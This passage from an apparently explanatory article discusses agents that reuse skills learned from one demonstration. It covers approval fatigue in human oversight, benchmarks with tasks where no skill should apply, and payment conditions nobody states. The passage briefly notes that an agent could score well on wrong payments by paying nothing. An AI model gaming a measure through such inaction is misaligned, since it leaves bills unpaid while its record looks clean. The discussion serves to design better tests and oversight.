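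These studies did not measure how often people notice the error when an agent asks for approval. Few of ALLOY's users noticed the changes on their own screens. A bookkeeper who has approved 40 correct payments in a row may approve the next without reading it, so asking less often could catch more errors than asking every time.

### Tests that include cases to leave alone

To compare these methods, researchers need tests in which an agent should sometimes not apply a lesson. *SkillSeam* (2026) has 100 tasks on subjects including expenses, files and scheduling. Some are ordinary uses of a skill. Others only sound like ordinary uses, could fit several skills, or match no skill in the collection, so the agent should use none.

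*SkillBuffBench* (2026) tests the content of a skill separately from the choice to use it. Agents attempt each task without skills, with skills a person selected, and with a library from which the software selects. The difference between the first two results shows how much good skills can help, and the difference between the last two shows how much worse the agent performs when it has to find the right skill.

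Neither design starts from a person's recording. A test of the bookkeeper's problem would combine the two by giving an agent one demonstration and then a mixture of invoices, credit notes and unrelated mail. It would count unpaid bills as well as wrong payments, since an agent could avoid wrong payments by paying nothing.

### Conditions that nobody states

Suppose the firm's parent company takes over one supplier's bills in May, and nobody tells the agent. The supplier's next document is an ordinary invoice with a positive amount, so it meets every stored condition. The agent would not ask about it, because all of its candidate programs would pay. A trial run on last year's records would show the program paying this supplier correctly. A judging model would have no information about the arrangement either.

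A request for confirmation gives the firm its best chance, because it shows the actual document to someone who may know about the arrangement. The bookkeeper might remember it on seeing the supplier's name, but a colleague covering for the bookkeeper who has never heard of it would probably approve the payment.
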